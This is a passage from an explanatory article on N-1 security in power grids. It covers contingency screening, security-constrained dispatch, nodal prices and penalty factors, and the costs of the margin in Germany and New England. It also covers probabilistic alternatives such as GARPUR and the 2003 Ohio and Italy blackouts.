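A contingency program starts with an estimate of the grid's state, removes one listed component at a time and recalculates the flows and voltages. It alerts the operator if an outage would break a limit. Balu and colleagues wrote that a list of all single outages on a large grid could exceed 5,000 cases. Testing every pair of 5,000 components would mean about 12.5 million cases. Utilities wanted results within a few minutes, or 15 at most, because after that the grid would have changed too much for the results to be reliable.

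In 1992, running a full calculation for every possible outage was too slow. Most outages cause no trouble, so operators could study only the dangerous ones. Some used a fixed list based on experience, which worked until one of the assumptions behind it stopped being true. Others ran a quick approximate calculation for every outage, ranked the results by severity, and ran the full calculation only for the worst cases.

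Ranking outages requires a single severity score for each one. A common choice is to divide the flow on each line by its limit, raise the result to some power and add the results for all the lines. The choice of power can change the ranking. For example, one outage might leave ten lines at 70 percent of their limits, while another leaves nine lines at 30 percent and one at 130 percent. Only the second causes an overload, but with squares the first scores 4.9 and the second 2.5. With eighth powers, the scores are about 0.6 and 8.2, so the overload correctly ranks higher. Petra and Aravena note that such rankings need careful tuning.

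A more dependable method is to solve the dispatch with few or no outages included, then test the result against the complete list. The program adds the outages that would break a limit and repeats both steps until the schedule passes every test. In the three-node grid, the first schedule has plant A at 300 MW and fails all three tests. Adding only the loss of AB brings plant A down to 150 MW, and the new schedule passes all three.

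In the linear model, this shortcut still finds the cheapest permitted schedule. Leaving out conditions cannot raise the cost of the cheapest schedule, so if that schedule satisfies every condition, no other permitted schedule costs less. The final check has to cover the full list because the screening alone doesn't show whether the schedule meets the conditions for the outages it skipped.

The savings are large because only a handful of outages usually affect the schedule, even when a grid's list has thousands. In *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning*, Alizadeh, Zeynali and colleagues (2026) shorten the problem further by dropping an outage when another that is at least as severe would break all the same limits. They also stress that the important outages change with demand and generation, which is a reason not to use a fixed list.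 Their method deliberately tolerates small violations to save computing time, so its final check measures how large the remaining violations are.

### From a warning to a new schedule

Suppose the contingency program finds that losing one line would overload another. Before changing any plant's output, PJM compares its own analysis with one run by the company that owns the lines. If the two differ, PJM follows the more cautious result while staff look for the modeling error, which they try to resolve within an hour. The dispatch program then receives the limit and a factor for each plant's effect on the line at risk of overload.

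Many plants take hours to start, so in real time the program mostly adjusts plants that are already on, which leaves it fewer options than the formula suggests. Operators use a separate calculation the day before to choose which plants will be running, based on a demand forecast and a similar set of outages. The Joint Board for the PJM/MISO Region reported a normal interval of five minutes between schedules. After each schedule, the cycle of measuring, testing and solving begins again.

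If PJM loses the software or data links it needs for this cycle, line owners analyze the grid as a backup. If they cannot do so either, PJM may no longer know whether the grid is secure. Its manual treats an unknown state as an emergency, and operators have 30 minutes to return the grid to limits already proved reliable.

### Why prices differ from place to place

A binding constraint makes electricity worth more in one place than in another. In PJM, MISO and other U.S. markets, the price at a node is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there without breaking any limit. It combines a common charge for energy with charges for congestion and for losses on the lines. If no constraint were binding, prices would differ between nodes only because of losses.

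In the preventive three-node schedule, the price at A is $20, because plant A could serve a new customer there without using any line. The price at B is $50. The price at C is also $50, although line AC is carrying only 50 of its 150 MW, because the schedule must allow for the possible loss of line AB. If AB failed, all of plant A's output would have to leave over AC, which would then be full, so extra power for C has to come from plant B.

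Customers at B pay 300 × $50 = $15,000 an hour, while the two plants receive $3,000 and $7,500. The remaining $4,500 is the shadow price of $30 multiplied by the 150 MW that plant A sends to B. Market operators distribute this congestion revenue under separate rules.

An older method of relieving lines, still available to U.S. operators, cancels transactions in a fixed order of priority without considering cost. The Joint Board for the PJM/MISO Region contrasted it with location-based prices, which give plants in the right places a reason to produce more. Most European markets instead set one price for each large zone and use redispatch to relieve the lines inside it.

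### Voltage and stability as flow limits

The linear model describes only real power, the kind that does useful work, so it cannot check voltage. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between electric and magnetic fields in each cycle and delivers no net energy. Voltage falls when reactive power runs short. The model also cannot check whether generators remain stable after a fault, and simulating how they swing takes far too long to repeat for every schedule that a dispatch program considers.

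Operators therefore run both kinds of study separately and give the dispatch program only a cap on flow. For voltage, PJM monitors groups of lines that carry power into or across a region. The group serving its eastern area has seven 500-kilovolt lines. A separate program starts from the latest state estimate and simulates larger and larger transfers over each group to find the point where voltage would collapse. It produces a new recommended cap about every five minutes, and the dispatch program needs only one extra inequality to keep the group's combined flow from exceeding it.

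To check stability, another program simulates faults using models of more than 3,000 generators. It typically calculates a maximum output for a particular plant, which the dispatch program treats like any other limit on that plant. PJM's written procedures also contain older caps, which are usually tighter because engineers had to make them safe over a wide range of conditions. After an unplanned outage, operators return to the written caps until the simulation accounts for the outage.

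Such a cap is accurate only near the conditions studied. If the schedule changes a lot, the true limit may move while the number in the dispatch program stays the same, which is why PJM recalculates the cap so often.

### Penalty prices

Sometimes no schedule can satisfy every condition, and a program with strict limits would then give no answer. Engineers therefore allow the schedule to exceed a limit at a stated price. They replace the limit E_l with E_l + s_l, where s_l is the size of the violation in megawatts, and add M × s_l to the total cost, where M is the penalty price.

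PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors*, a section of its tariff, sets the default penalty for real-time dispatch at $2,000 per megawatt-hour. This is the maximum cost allowed in the program for removing one megawatt of violation for an hour. Suppose that moving one megawatt of output from a plant that costs $20 per megawatt-hour to one that costs $50 takes only 0.01 MW off the constrained line. Removing a full megawatt would cost $30 / 0.01 = $3,000 an hour, so the program would leave the violation in place even though plants that could fix it were available.

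The penalty also affects prices. Suppose plant B in the three-node grid can produce only 140 MW. Plant A then has to supply 160 MW, and if line AB failed, the route through C would carry all 160 MW, 10 MW over its limit. If the program treats AC and CB as one limit, it adds 10 × $2,000 = $20,000 an hour to the total cost. One more megawatt-hour for B would have to come from plant A and would increase the violation, so the price at B rises to $20 + $2,000 = $2,020.

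When PJM prepares the next day's schedule, it normally uses a much higher penalty of $30,000, which makes violations a last resort. A penalty this high can make the problem very hard to solve. In January 2026, PJM cut it to $2,000 for a list of constraints that had made valid solutions difficult to reach (PJM, 2026).

Penalties have become a large part of the price of power in PJM. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, which independently oversees PJM's markets, estimates that penalties made up $14.75 of the average real-time price of $72.54 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026. A year earlier, they made up $5.32 of $51.75. The number of violations, counting each constraint in each market interval, nearly doubled to 22,551.

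In most of these violations, PJM had deliberately lowered the limit. Its operators typically enter a line's limit at 5 percent below the actual rating, so the penalty can take effect before the line reaches that rating. A violation in the dispatch program therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a line was, or would have been, overloaded. Monitoring Analytics objects to the practice. It considers about 94 percent of the penalties from lowered limits incorrect, and wants PJM to justify any reduction with a detailed analysis.

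The program can violate an N-1 limit by accepting a penalty, but operators must still deal with the violation. When simulations show that an outage would push a line above its emergency rating, PJM gives its operators 30 minutes to correct the problem by every effective means short of load shedding. They may disconnect customers before the outage occurs only if the flow would exceed an even higher rating and the analysis indicates a possible cascade.

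### What the linear model leaves out

The simplified flow equation assumes that voltage is the same everywhere, that lines have no resistance and that phase angles differ only slightly. The true flow depends on the sine of the angle difference, so using the angle itself overstates the flow by about 0.5 percent at 10 degrees and nearly 5 percent at 30 degrees. The basic model also omits losses and reactive power, so a schedule can pass all the model's tests and still leave voltage too low somewhere.

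The full problem replaces the simple equation with the alternating-current equations, which contain sines, cosines and products of voltages. In the preventive version that Alizadeh and colleagues write out, every outage has its own set of voltages and angles, so a grid with 10,000 nodes and 10,000 outages has about 200 million unknowns. After each outage, one balancing generator adjusts to cover changes in losses, and all the others must keep the same real power output as before the failure.

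In the linear problem, a schedule that no small change can improve is the cheapest of all. The nonlinear problem is harder, and not only because of its size. It can have many such schedules with different costs, and a solver may stop at one without any sign that a better one exists. Shadow prices also lose their clear meaning in the nonlinear problem. According to Petra and Aravena, operators have therefore used mostly linear models to set prices and find a schedule, which they then adjust to satisfy the full equations.

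The problem is also harder because a switch is either open or closed, and because a control room can carry out only a limited number of actions after a failure. *State-of-the-art, challenges, and future trends in security constrained optimal power flow* (Capitanescu, Martinez Ramos and colleagues) lists both among the field's main challenges, along with stability limits and uncertainty about the hours ahead.

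### The Grid Optimization Competition

ARPA-E, the U.S. agency for early-stage energy research, set up the Grid Optimization Competition to test how well new software could solve the full problem. In the first challenge, entrants had to find the cheapest schedule that could withstand the loss of any one listed line or generator. They had to use the nonlinear equations and include the automatic response of generators and voltage controls after each failure.

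The final event used 17 artificial grids with 20 scenarios each, and three real industry grids whose detailed results are confidential. Half of the artificial-grid scenarios had a time limit of 10 minutes and the other half 45 minutes. All entrants ran on the same six 24-core computers, which the organizers chose to resemble what grid operators already had.

Petra and Aravena's entry, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, started with the cheapest schedule that ignored outages. The program then tested outages on many processors at once, starting with those a quick screening ranked as most serious. For each bad result, it added an approximate penalty to the main problem, which it kept re-solving while the tests continued. It needed two or three passes through the list of outages, where earlier methods might need tens. It found the best known schedule, or one very close to it, across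 the range of grid sizes.

They also ran it on an artificial model of the western North American grid, with 10,000 nodes, 2,485 generators and 10,000 outages. Without security limits, the solver ran the cheapest generators at full capacity. One of them was behind a transformer. If the transformer failed, the generator could not reduce its output enough, leaving a large mismatch between supply and demand. The secure schedule ran this generator at a lower level before any failure and spread production more widely. That cut the mismatch by more than 100 MW but did not eliminate it. The competition, like everyday dispatch, allowed violations but charged a penalty for them.

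The results show that software can find good nonlinear schedules for grids of realistic size on ordinary control-room hardware. Petra and Aravena report that their method can handle up to 70,000 nodes in 15 minutes, which is more nodes than any operator now needs. However, they measured its quality against other entrants, and nobody knows how far the winning schedules were from the true minimum. Even the shorter time limit, 10 minutes, was twice the usual dispatch interval. The challenge also tested the grid only after its automatic controls had settled, so a schedule could pass even if it let generators fall out of step in the first seconds after a fault.

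## What does the margin cost, and when is it worth paying?

Electricity bills don't list the cost of N-1 separately. To find it, an operator would have to solve each dispatch twice, with and without the outage conditions, and compare the totals. In the three-node grid, 300 MW of demand can be met by distant plant A at $20/MWh or local plant B at $50/MWh. Dispatch costs $10,500 an hour with the outage conditions and $6,000 without them, so the margin costs $4,500 an hour. Published figures for real grids usually combine this cost with others.

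### Germany's congestion bill

German electricity trades at one price nationwide, even when the grid can't carry the power from seller to buyer. Wind and solar plants have multiplied in regions with little demand, and new lines take years to build. Grid operators therefore pay some plants to produce less and others, beyond the bottleneck, to produce more, so that the grid stays N-1 secure (Molodchyk, Drögehorn and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Stochastic (N-1)-Secure Redispatch*).

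Managing congestion cost a provisional €3.07 billion in 2025, about 4 percent more than in 2024, according to the energy regulator's annual review (Bundesnetzagentur, *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025*, 2026). The government later put the total at €3.08 billion (Deutscher Bundestag, *Kosten für das Netzengpassmanagement 2024 und 2025*, 2026). The most recent quarterly figures were 11 percent lower than a year earlier (Bundesnetzagentur, *Congestion management in Q1 2026*, 2026).

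| Cost | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Redispatch of conventional plants | €1,176 million | €282 million |
| Compensation for curtailed renewable plants | €433 million | €55 million |
| Keeping and running reserve plants | €1,359 million | €430 million |
| Countertrading (trades that offset a flow) | €102 million | €17 million |
| Total | €3,071 million | €784 million |

None of these figures isolates N-1's share. Some redispatch would be necessary without the rule, because the market's schedule can overload lines even when every component is working. Congestion in local distribution networks, rather than the transmission grid, accounted for about 35 percent of the renewable output that operators curtailed in 2025. The total is therefore an upper limit on what N-1 adds to congestion costs, and the true amount could be much lower.

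Grid operators expect the bill to grow. Their June 2026 forecast, published by the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), is €4.58 billion for 2027 and €4.87 billion a year from 2029 to 2031. The forecast depends heavily on weather, fuel prices and which plants are available.

U.S. markets usually report congestion revenue instead, but this doesn't measure the cost of the limits either, and it can rise when the margin gets cheaper. In the three-node grid, the cost and the congestion revenue both happen to be $4,500 an hour. If lines AC and CB could each carry 200 MW instead of 150, plant A could supply 200 MW and the margin would cost only $3,000 an hour, but congestion revenue would rise to 200 × $30 = $6,000 an hour.

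### A stricter rule in New England

In *Multiarea System Reliability*, Guler (2009) estimated how a change in the security rule would affect the day-ahead market of ISO New England, the region's grid operator. Guler ran the operator's market software with actual bids and offers for sample days between July 2005 and June 2006. Güler, Gross and colleagues (2011), including two of the operator's engineers, returned to the subject in *The Economic Evaluation of System Security Criterion in a Competitive Market Environment*.

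New England's rule was already stricter than plain N-1 because it covered the loss of certain pairs of lines as well as single failures. These pairs ran into four areas that import power, including Boston and Connecticut. Operators guarded against single failures preventively and relied on corrective action for the pairs. Guler compared this rule with a looser one that ignored the pairs and a stricter one that guarded against them preventively. Guler measured the difference in market surplus, which is the most that buyers would have paid for their electricity minus what sellers asked for it.

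In October 2005, partway through the period, a buyer with about a quarter of the region's demand changed its bidding. Until then only about 10 percent of its demand had depended on price, and afterward all of it did. Before the change, the looser rule raised the surplus by an average of 0.9 percent, and the stricter one lowered it by 2.1 percent. After the change, the looser rule raised it by only 0.1 percent, and the stricter one lowered it by 0.6 percent. When a tighter limit raises the price in Boston, price-sensitive buyers give up the electricity they value least, and the operator needs less output from expensive local plants.

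Guler concluded that a stricter rule need not make a market less efficient, provided that demand responds to price and operators use corrective action well. The averages support a weaker claim, since the stricter rule still cost something after October. The season may also explain part of the improvement, because July and August, when New England's demand is highest, both came before the buyer's change. Even 0.1 percent of the total surplus can be a lot of money. In a related study of peak hours, Guler valued demand that did not respond to price at $1,000/MWh, which puts the total surplus at millions of dollars an hour.

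Guler judged the existing rule the best of the three for this market. Dropping the pairs of failures would have gained very little, and guarding against them preventively would have cost more than the existing corrective approach. The study doesn't measure the cost of N-1 itself, because even the loosest rule included all the single failures.

### A break-even calculation

The main economic objection to N-1 is that it treats likely and unlikely failures alike and ignores how much damage each would do. It requires the same protection against losing a line through a forest in a gale as against losing an underground cable on a calm day.

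The three-node grid shows what the rule leaves out. Suppose that only line AB is exposed to the weather, and that the chance of losing AC or CB is negligible. Without the margin, losing AB would overload the other route and black out all 300 MW of demand for five hours. The calculation also needs a value of lost load, an estimate of what one megawatt-hour of undelivered electricity costs customers. At $10,000/MWh, the loss is

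300 MW × 5 hours × $10,000 = $15 million

The margin costs $4,500 an hour, so it pays for itself only if the chance of losing AB in that hour is more than

$4,500 / $15,000,000 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

On a calm day with a chance of 1 in 10,000, the margin prevents an expected loss of $1,500 an hour, a third of what it costs. In a storm with a chance of 1 in 1,000, it prevents an expected loss of $15,000 an hour and is well worth having. With 200 storm hours a year, the annual totals are:

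| Policy | Cost of the margin | Expected blackout losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never keep the margin | $0 | $15.8 million | $15.8 million |
| Always keep it | $39.4 million | $0 | $39.4 million |
| Keep it only in storms | $0.9 million | $12.8 million | $13.7 million |

On these numbers, the fixed rule is the worst of the three policies, but the ranking could easily change. If AC and CB were each as likely to fail as AB, the chance of losing one of the three lines on a calm day would be about 3 in 10,000, and the margin would break even.

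Rare disasters affect the result more. Large blackouts are more common than a bell curve would suggest. Suppose that one failure in 100 starts a cascade that costs $5 billion. This adds $50 million to the expected loss from each failure, bringing it to about $65 million. The break-even chance falls to about 0.7 in 10,000, which is below the calm-day figure. Keeping the margin all year is then the cheapest policy, while keeping it only in storms would cost about $57 million.

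### Putting probabilities into the rule

GARPUR, a European research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, developed a rule that applies this kind of calculation to a whole grid. Seven transmission operators took part, along with 12 universities and research centers. According to GARPUR's *Final Report Summary*, a new rule was needed because generation had become less predictable and the grid more complex, which called for a better balance between reliability and cost.

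In simplified form, the operator chooses the dispatch P that minimizes

C(P) + the sum over all outages k of p_k × [(1 − q_k) × R_k + q_k × B_k]

Here C(P) is the cost of the dispatch, and p_k is the chance of outage k in the period, which changes with the weather. R_k is the cost of the planned response, q_k is the chance that the response fails, and B_k is the cost of the resulting blackout.

According to *Results and recommendations towards stakeholders* (Wehenkel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2017), the dispatch must also meet a reliability target, such as a 99 percent chance of no severe interruption. No computer can evaluate every combination of failures, so the operator may leave out a group of events if their combined expected cost is below a set threshold. The contingency list therefore grows in a storm, when it may include double failures, and shrinks in mild weather. If no available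 dispatch can meet the target, the operator raises the threshold by the smallest amount that makes the problem solvable.

The term q_k makes corrective action a calculated risk. In the three-node grid, running plant A at 180 MW saves $900 an hour but depends on plant B responding in time after AB fails. If a failed response leads to the same $15 million loss, the saving is worth the risk only when the response fails less than 6 percent of the time in a storm, or less than 60 percent of the time on a calm day.

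France's transmission operator, RTE, tested the approach on a simulation of the country's southeastern grid using 2013 data. The program first made day-ahead decisions from a single forecast. It then adjusted them for about 100 possible versions of the next day and simulated outages, including cases where the corrective action failed. RTE compared four rules: no protection against outages, strictly preventive N-1, the GARPUR method with single failures only, and the same method with some double failures added.

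GARPUR's *Results from pilot testing using the quantification platform prototype* (2017) reports that strictly preventive N-1 cost more than the probabilistic rule and was only very slightly more reliable. Adding double failures raised the cost for little benefit. When RTE raised the assumed failure rates, the probabilistic rule produced schedules much like those of preventive N-1, which suggests that preventive N-1 makes sense in difficult conditions.

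RTE called for caution about these results. The simulation used a linear model without voltage or stability limits, and left out both the reliability target and the method for shortening the list. It also assumed that any failed corrective action would cause a blackout, which gave one uncertain number too much influence. The comparison with a strictly preventive version of N-1 probably also overstates what operators would save, because they already use some corrective action under the rule.

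Other trials were closer to everyday work. In Iceland, the grid company Landsnet calculated risk from measurements taken every few minutes, using failure rates that depended on the weather. The results agreed well with its operators' experience and added useful information to the N-1 check. In Norway, Statnett compared two ways to strengthen the supply to the Stavanger area. The more secure option cost far more than the interruptions it was likely to prevent, and choosing the other saved about 25 percent, or €130 million. This is the project's clearest saving, but it came from a decision about what to build, so it is weak evidence about savings in hourly dispatch.

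### Why operators keep the fixed list

Wehenkel and colleagues hoped probabilistic methods would be in use across Europe within about ten years, but EU law still requires N-1. The project's survey of transmission operators found some use of probabilities in long-term planning but almost none in short-term operation. Operators described the methods as laborious and hard to explain, and said they lacked reliable data.

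The data are scarce partly because failures are rare. A line with 200 storm hours a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in each would fail in a storm once every five years on average. Estimating that chance well from the line's own record would take decades, by which time the line and the trees around it would have changed. Engineers can pool records from similar lines, but they then have to decide which lines are similar. The value of lost load is also uncertain. Wehenkel and colleagues suggest borrowing figures from comparable countries where necessary, but would prefer each country to collect its own.

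A fixed list is also easier to audit. A regulator can simulate the listed outages and check whether the grid would have stayed within its limits. Under a probabilistic rule, the regulator would have to judge whether 2 in 10,000 was a reasonable estimate for a particular afternoon. An operator that gave up the margin and then had a blackout would find that estimate hard to defend, even if it had been sound. Customers may also disagree about the trade-off, since a new rule can lower costs for some while making supply less reliable for others.

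Operators can allow for uncertainty without assigning probabilities. In *Cautious operation planning under uncertainties*, Capitanescu, Fliscounakis and colleagues keep the usual N-1 list but replace the single forecast with a range for the power entering or leaving the grid at each node. For each outage, their program searches those ranges for the worst case that the next day's preventive and corrective actions could not handle. If it finds one, it changes the day-ahead plan, for example by starting another plant, and searches again. They tried the method on a 1,203-node model of a real grid. The method needs no failure rates, but someone still has to choose the ranges, and the search may miss some dangerous cases.

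The possibility of a very large loss is probably the best argument for the fixed rule. In the break-even example, a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion cascade was enough to reverse the answer, and no operator has seen enough cascades that large to estimate such a probability with confidence.

### Getting more from the same lines

Some of the cost comes from cautious line limits, which operators can improve while keeping N-1, for example by basing them on the weather. If cool air raises the limits on AC and CB by 10 percent, from 150 to 165 MW, plant A can produce 15 MW more and the margin costs $450 an hour less. Ratings that include wind can allow more, because moving air cools a line. However, strong wind also makes outages more likely, so the extra capacity may be available when the margin is most valuable.

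Batteries offer another way, by making corrective action faster. German operators call large batteries installed for this purpose grid boosters. Suppose the three-node grid has a 30 MW battery beside plant B, and plant A runs at 180 MW. If AB fails, the battery discharges at full power within seconds, while plant A cuts its output by 30 MW or a second battery beside it absorbs that amount. This brings AC and CB back to 150 MW long before they overheat. If plant B needs 15 minutes to take over, the battery has to deliver only 7.5 MWh.

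The battery saves $900 an hour, the same as a fast response from plant B, so it is mainly useful on grids where plants respond slowly. The saving has to cover the cost of the battery, which must stay charged and available whenever the operator relies on it. A control fault or a lost signal could turn a single line failure into an overload that nobody has time to fix.

Better treatment of forecasts may help too. Operators usually plan redispatch from a single forecast of wind and sun, with a fixed safety margin for errors. Molodchyk and colleagues, who include engineers from the German transmission operator 50Hertz, describe each wind or solar plant's output as an average plus a random error. Their program calculates a redispatch that adjusts as the errors become known. Like ordinary dispatch programs, it adds outage limits in rounds, but it tests each outage against 10,000 random samples.

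The first solution for a 118-node test grid with 24 wind and solar plants ignored outages. Three line failures would each have overloaded the same line in more than 99 percent of samples, by up to 12.8 MW on average. After the program added limits for the worst of these, one outage still caused an overload in about 7 percent of samples. The next round removed that overload. The calculation took 53 seconds in total. Solving the 10,000 cases separately took 1,355 seconds and gave almost identical plant outputs.

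The test measured speed and accuracy but not savings, and the method may be more cautious than it needs to be. To keep the chance of breaking a limit below 5 percent for any pattern of errors, it requires

average flow + 4.47 × standard deviation ≤ limit

If the standard deviation is 5 MW, the average flow has to stay about 22 MW below the limit. About 8 MW would be enough if the errors followed a bell curve. The results in this test were close to a bell curve, so a less general formula could probably have freed some capacity.

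### How much demand a grid can accept

N-1 also limits how much new demand a grid can accept, which has become a pressing issue as companies look for data center sites. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Security Modeling Fidelity on Hyperscale Data Center Hosting Capacity Assessment*, calculated the largest constant load that a 24-node test grid could supply at each node throughout a peak day, then repeated the calculation with fewer and fewer security requirements.

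With all the requirements in place, the average capacity was 444 MW. Without the limits for line outages, it rose to 532 MW, so a planner who left them out would overestimate the capacity by about 20 percent. Removing the reserve requirement as well raised the average to 630 MW. Wan and colleagues count only the line limits as N-1, but the reserve covers the loss of the largest plant, which is also a single failure. Together, the two requirements reduced the average capacity by 186 MW, or about 30 percent.

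The line-outage limits affected some nodes far more than others. One node with only two lines and no power plant could accept about 1 MW with the limits and 46 MW without them. At another, the limits reduced the capacity by 292 MW. Eight well-connected nodes could each accept 722 MW with or without the limits, because that was all the generation left after subtracting 400 MW of reserve and 2,283 MW of existing peak demand from the 3,405 MW of plants.

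These results come from a small test grid and a linear model. Wan and colleagues also required the grid to keep serving the data center after every outage. An owner willing to switch the data center off within minutes of a failure might be able to connect a larger load at the weaker nodes, but the grid would then depend on the owner doing so.

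## How often has the margin held, and what happened when operators lost it?

North America's high-voltage grid loses lines or transformers without warning about 17 times a day, and customers rarely notice. This figure is the sum of the 2024 unplanned outage rates that NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists for each cause. It amounts to roughly 6,100 events a year on a network of about 30,000 circuits and 5,800 transformers. Weather other than lightning is the most common cause, followed by failed equipment on the lines.

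Very few of these events cut off customers. About 4,200 occur each year, excluding those caused by weather and lightning. In 2024 only six transmission events unrelated to weather led to a reported loss of supply, or about one in 700. The median loss was also small, at 86 MW. The ratio is rough, because the hourly rates may not match 2024 exactly and the smallest losses fall below the reporting threshold.

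Power plants fail more often than lines. NERC doesn't count every breakdown, but its forced-outage rate for plants was 7.7 percent in 2024. That rate is roughly the share of capacity that breakdowns make unavailable when it is needed. The comparable figure for lines above 200 kilovolts was 0.28 percent. The plant rate rose to 9.2 percent in 2025, above the usual 7 to 8 percent, mainly because coal and combined-cycle gas plants did worse, according to the American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of NERC's next annual review.

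The grid's frequency provides the best evidence that it can absorb the loss of a plant. In 2024 NERC analyzed 145 sudden losses of generation across the four separate grids of the United States and Canada. In every case the frequency stayed at least 0.33 cycles per second above the level at which automatic load shedding begins. Over five years, no loss was larger than its grid was prepared for, although one in Québec reached 96 percent of that size.

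Operators had to shed load in an energy emergency only once in 2024. A generator in the western grid tripped, and the plants that operators called on to replace it also failed. Customers lost about 108 MWh of supply over 26 minutes.

### What the good record can prove

These figures show that single failures seldom interrupt supply on a grid that follows the N-1 rule. They don't show how many interruptions the rule prevented, because no comparable grid runs without it. Most single outages would probably do no harm even on a grid dispatched purely to minimize cost, because only a few of the outages on the contingency list affect the schedule.

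Other safeguards also help prevent large blackouts. Commonwealth Associates' *Overview of the North American Electric Power System*, which reprints a chapter of the 2003 blackout investigation, attributes the rarity of these blackouts to several layers of protection, including studies that run from years ahead to real time, spare generating and transmission capacity, and backups for critical equipment and computers. Since nearly every operator uses all of them, researchers cannot use outage statistics to separate their effects.

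The rule also has little effect on the power cuts customers know best, because most of those start on local distribution wires, when a car hits a pole or a branch falls, and N-1 applies to the transmission grid. It doesn't cover hurricanes either. Helene caused 431 transmission outages in ten states in September 2024, the most of any event in NERC's analysis, which begins in 2015. Helene and Milton, which struck less than two weeks later, left more than 4.7 million customers without power by damaging both transmission and distribution systems.

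### The winter of 2025/26

Severe cold tests the grid differently, by disabling many plants just as demand peaks. Operators shed load for 70.5 hours during the February 2021 freeze, which hit Texas hardest, and for 35.5 hours during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Another cold spell covered most of the United States in January 2024, but operators shed no load. The Northwest got through five days of near-record cold by importing an average of 4,900 MW.

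The most recent test came in early 2026. FERC's *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*, a joint study with NERC, again found improvement. Howland (2026) reported in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* that better preparation and power transfers between regions played key roles in avoiding planned blackouts.

The margin may still have been thin. Patel (2026) said in *Five Winters After Uri* that the system had run "very close to the edge" during Winter Storm Fern. NERC's chief executive, Robb (2026), told Congress in March that 13 of the 23 areas in NERC's long-term assessment face supply problems over the next decade, as new lines and plants lag behind demand from data centers and other large users.

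This evidence is mostly about adequacy rather than N-1 security. A winter without planned blackouts shows that operators had enough plants to meet demand, but it is weak evidence that the grid could have withstood the loss of any one line.

### Two classes of blackout

Failures of the margin are easier to study than its successes, because large blackouts lead to detailed investigations. In a 2023 review, Capitanescu, of the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, divided the root causes of large blackouts into two classes. In the first, operators did not keep the grid N-1 secure, or did not respond to a failure well enough or soon enough. In the second, several components failed together in a way the grid was not designed to withstand, as in a natural disaster.

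Capitanescu argues that meeting the N-1 criterion would have prevented the blackouts in the first class, and that most large blackouts belong to it. In Turkey in 2015, for example, the operator ran the grid in an insecure state while four important lines were out for maintenance. The next failure brought the whole grid down within seconds, and 70 million people lost power.

Four other cases show how operators come to be in this position. The times are local.

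| Blackout | How the grid became insecure | Time before the rapid cascade | Lost power |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. and Canada, August 14, 2003 | A line hit a tree at 15:05 | About an hour | 50 million people |
| Italy, September 28, 2003 | A line hit a tree at 03:01 | 24 minutes | 56 million people |
| Western Europe, November 4, 2006 | An operator switched off a line at 21:38 | 32 minutes | More than 15 million households |
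| U.S. Southwest and Mexico, September 8, 2011 | It was already insecure before the first line failed | Under a minute | 2.7 million customers |

### Ohio, August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force simulated the northern Ohio grid as it stood just before 15:05 and found that it could have survived any one of more than 800 contingencies. So the grid still passed the N-1 test, even though a large generator near Cleveland had tripped at 13:31 and the area was importing a lot of power.

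At 15:05 the Harding-Chamberlin line sagged into a tree and tripped. The grid survived this failure too, as the simulation predicted, but it was no longer certain to survive the next one. NERC's policy gave the operator, FirstEnergy, at most 30 minutes to make the grid secure again.

FirstEnergy's operators didn't know that they had lost a line, because their control room's alarm software had stopped working at 14:14 without warning. They took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Computer staff restarted a failed server shortly after 15:00 but didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working again. Neighboring companies and power plants called to describe signs of trouble, but the operators couldn't match these reports with what they saw on their screens. FirstEnergy had a contingency program that could have revealed the danger, but didn't run it routinely.

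MISO, the area's reliability coordinator, had its own state estimator and contingency program and should also have caught the problem. Shortly after noon, the estimator stopped giving usable results because it had the wrong status for a line in Indiana. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to set the program to run automatically again. By the time someone noticed, another line had tripped, and the estimator failed again because it had no signal for that outage. MISO did not have the full analysis working again until about 16:04.

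By then two more major lines had hit trees, at 15:32 and 15:41. Their power moved onto smaller lines, which began to fail. The rapid cascade started when the Sammis-Star line tripped just before 16:06. The investigators estimated that shedding about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the cascade.

The trees also made the line ratings wrong. The three major lines were carrying 44, 88 and 93 percent of their ratings when they tripped. FirstEnergy had not cut back the trees beneath them far enough for the lines to carry their full rated load safely. Working alarms would have alerted the operators that a line was gone, and a contingency program would have warned them of overloads, but neither could have predicted that a line at 44 percent of its rating was about to fail.

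Capitanescu puts this blackout in the second class, which covers blackouts with several related failures. The first class seems to fit it better, because it includes failures that operators handle too slowly. The lines did not all fail at once, and for about an hour the operators could have acted if they had known the state of the grid.

Control rooms still lose their tools fairly often. NERC recorded 42 significant failures of control-room systems in 2024, including 27 complete losses of monitoring or control and 10 losses of the state estimator or contingency program. One control center lost its connection to another when a software license expired. Another operator lost all monitoring and control after staff replaced a faulty clock and set up the new one incorrectly.

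None of the 42 tool failures led to the loss of a line, a generator or any customer load. The average outage over five years lasted 77 minutes, longer than the Ohio grid took to go from its first lost line to a cascade. Better backups may partly explain this record, but a tool outage also does little harm if the grid happens to be secure and nothing else fails in the meantime.

### Italy, September 2003

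Six weeks later, Swiss operators knew within moments that they had lost a line. At 03:01 on September 28, the Lukmanier line, which carried power across the Alps toward Italy, arced to a tree and tripped. Italy was importing about 7,000 MW at the time, because foreign power was cheaper than running its own plants at night. Much of the line's flow shifted to a second Swiss line, San Bernardino, which could carry the overload for only about 15 minutes.

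The operators first tried to put the Lukmanier line back in service, but a protective device blocked the attempt because the phase angles at the line's two ends had moved too far apart. At 03:11, ten minutes after the failure, the Swiss coordination center phoned the Italian operator and asked it to cut imports by about 300 MW. Italy did so by 03:21, but this only brought imports back to the agreed schedule. At 03:25 the San Bernardino line, still overloaded and sagging, hit a tree as well.

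The remaining lines into Italy tripped within about 12 seconds. Italian generators could not replace the lost imports, and less than three minutes later the whole mainland was blacked out. Capitanescu reports that some people were without power for up to 16 hours.

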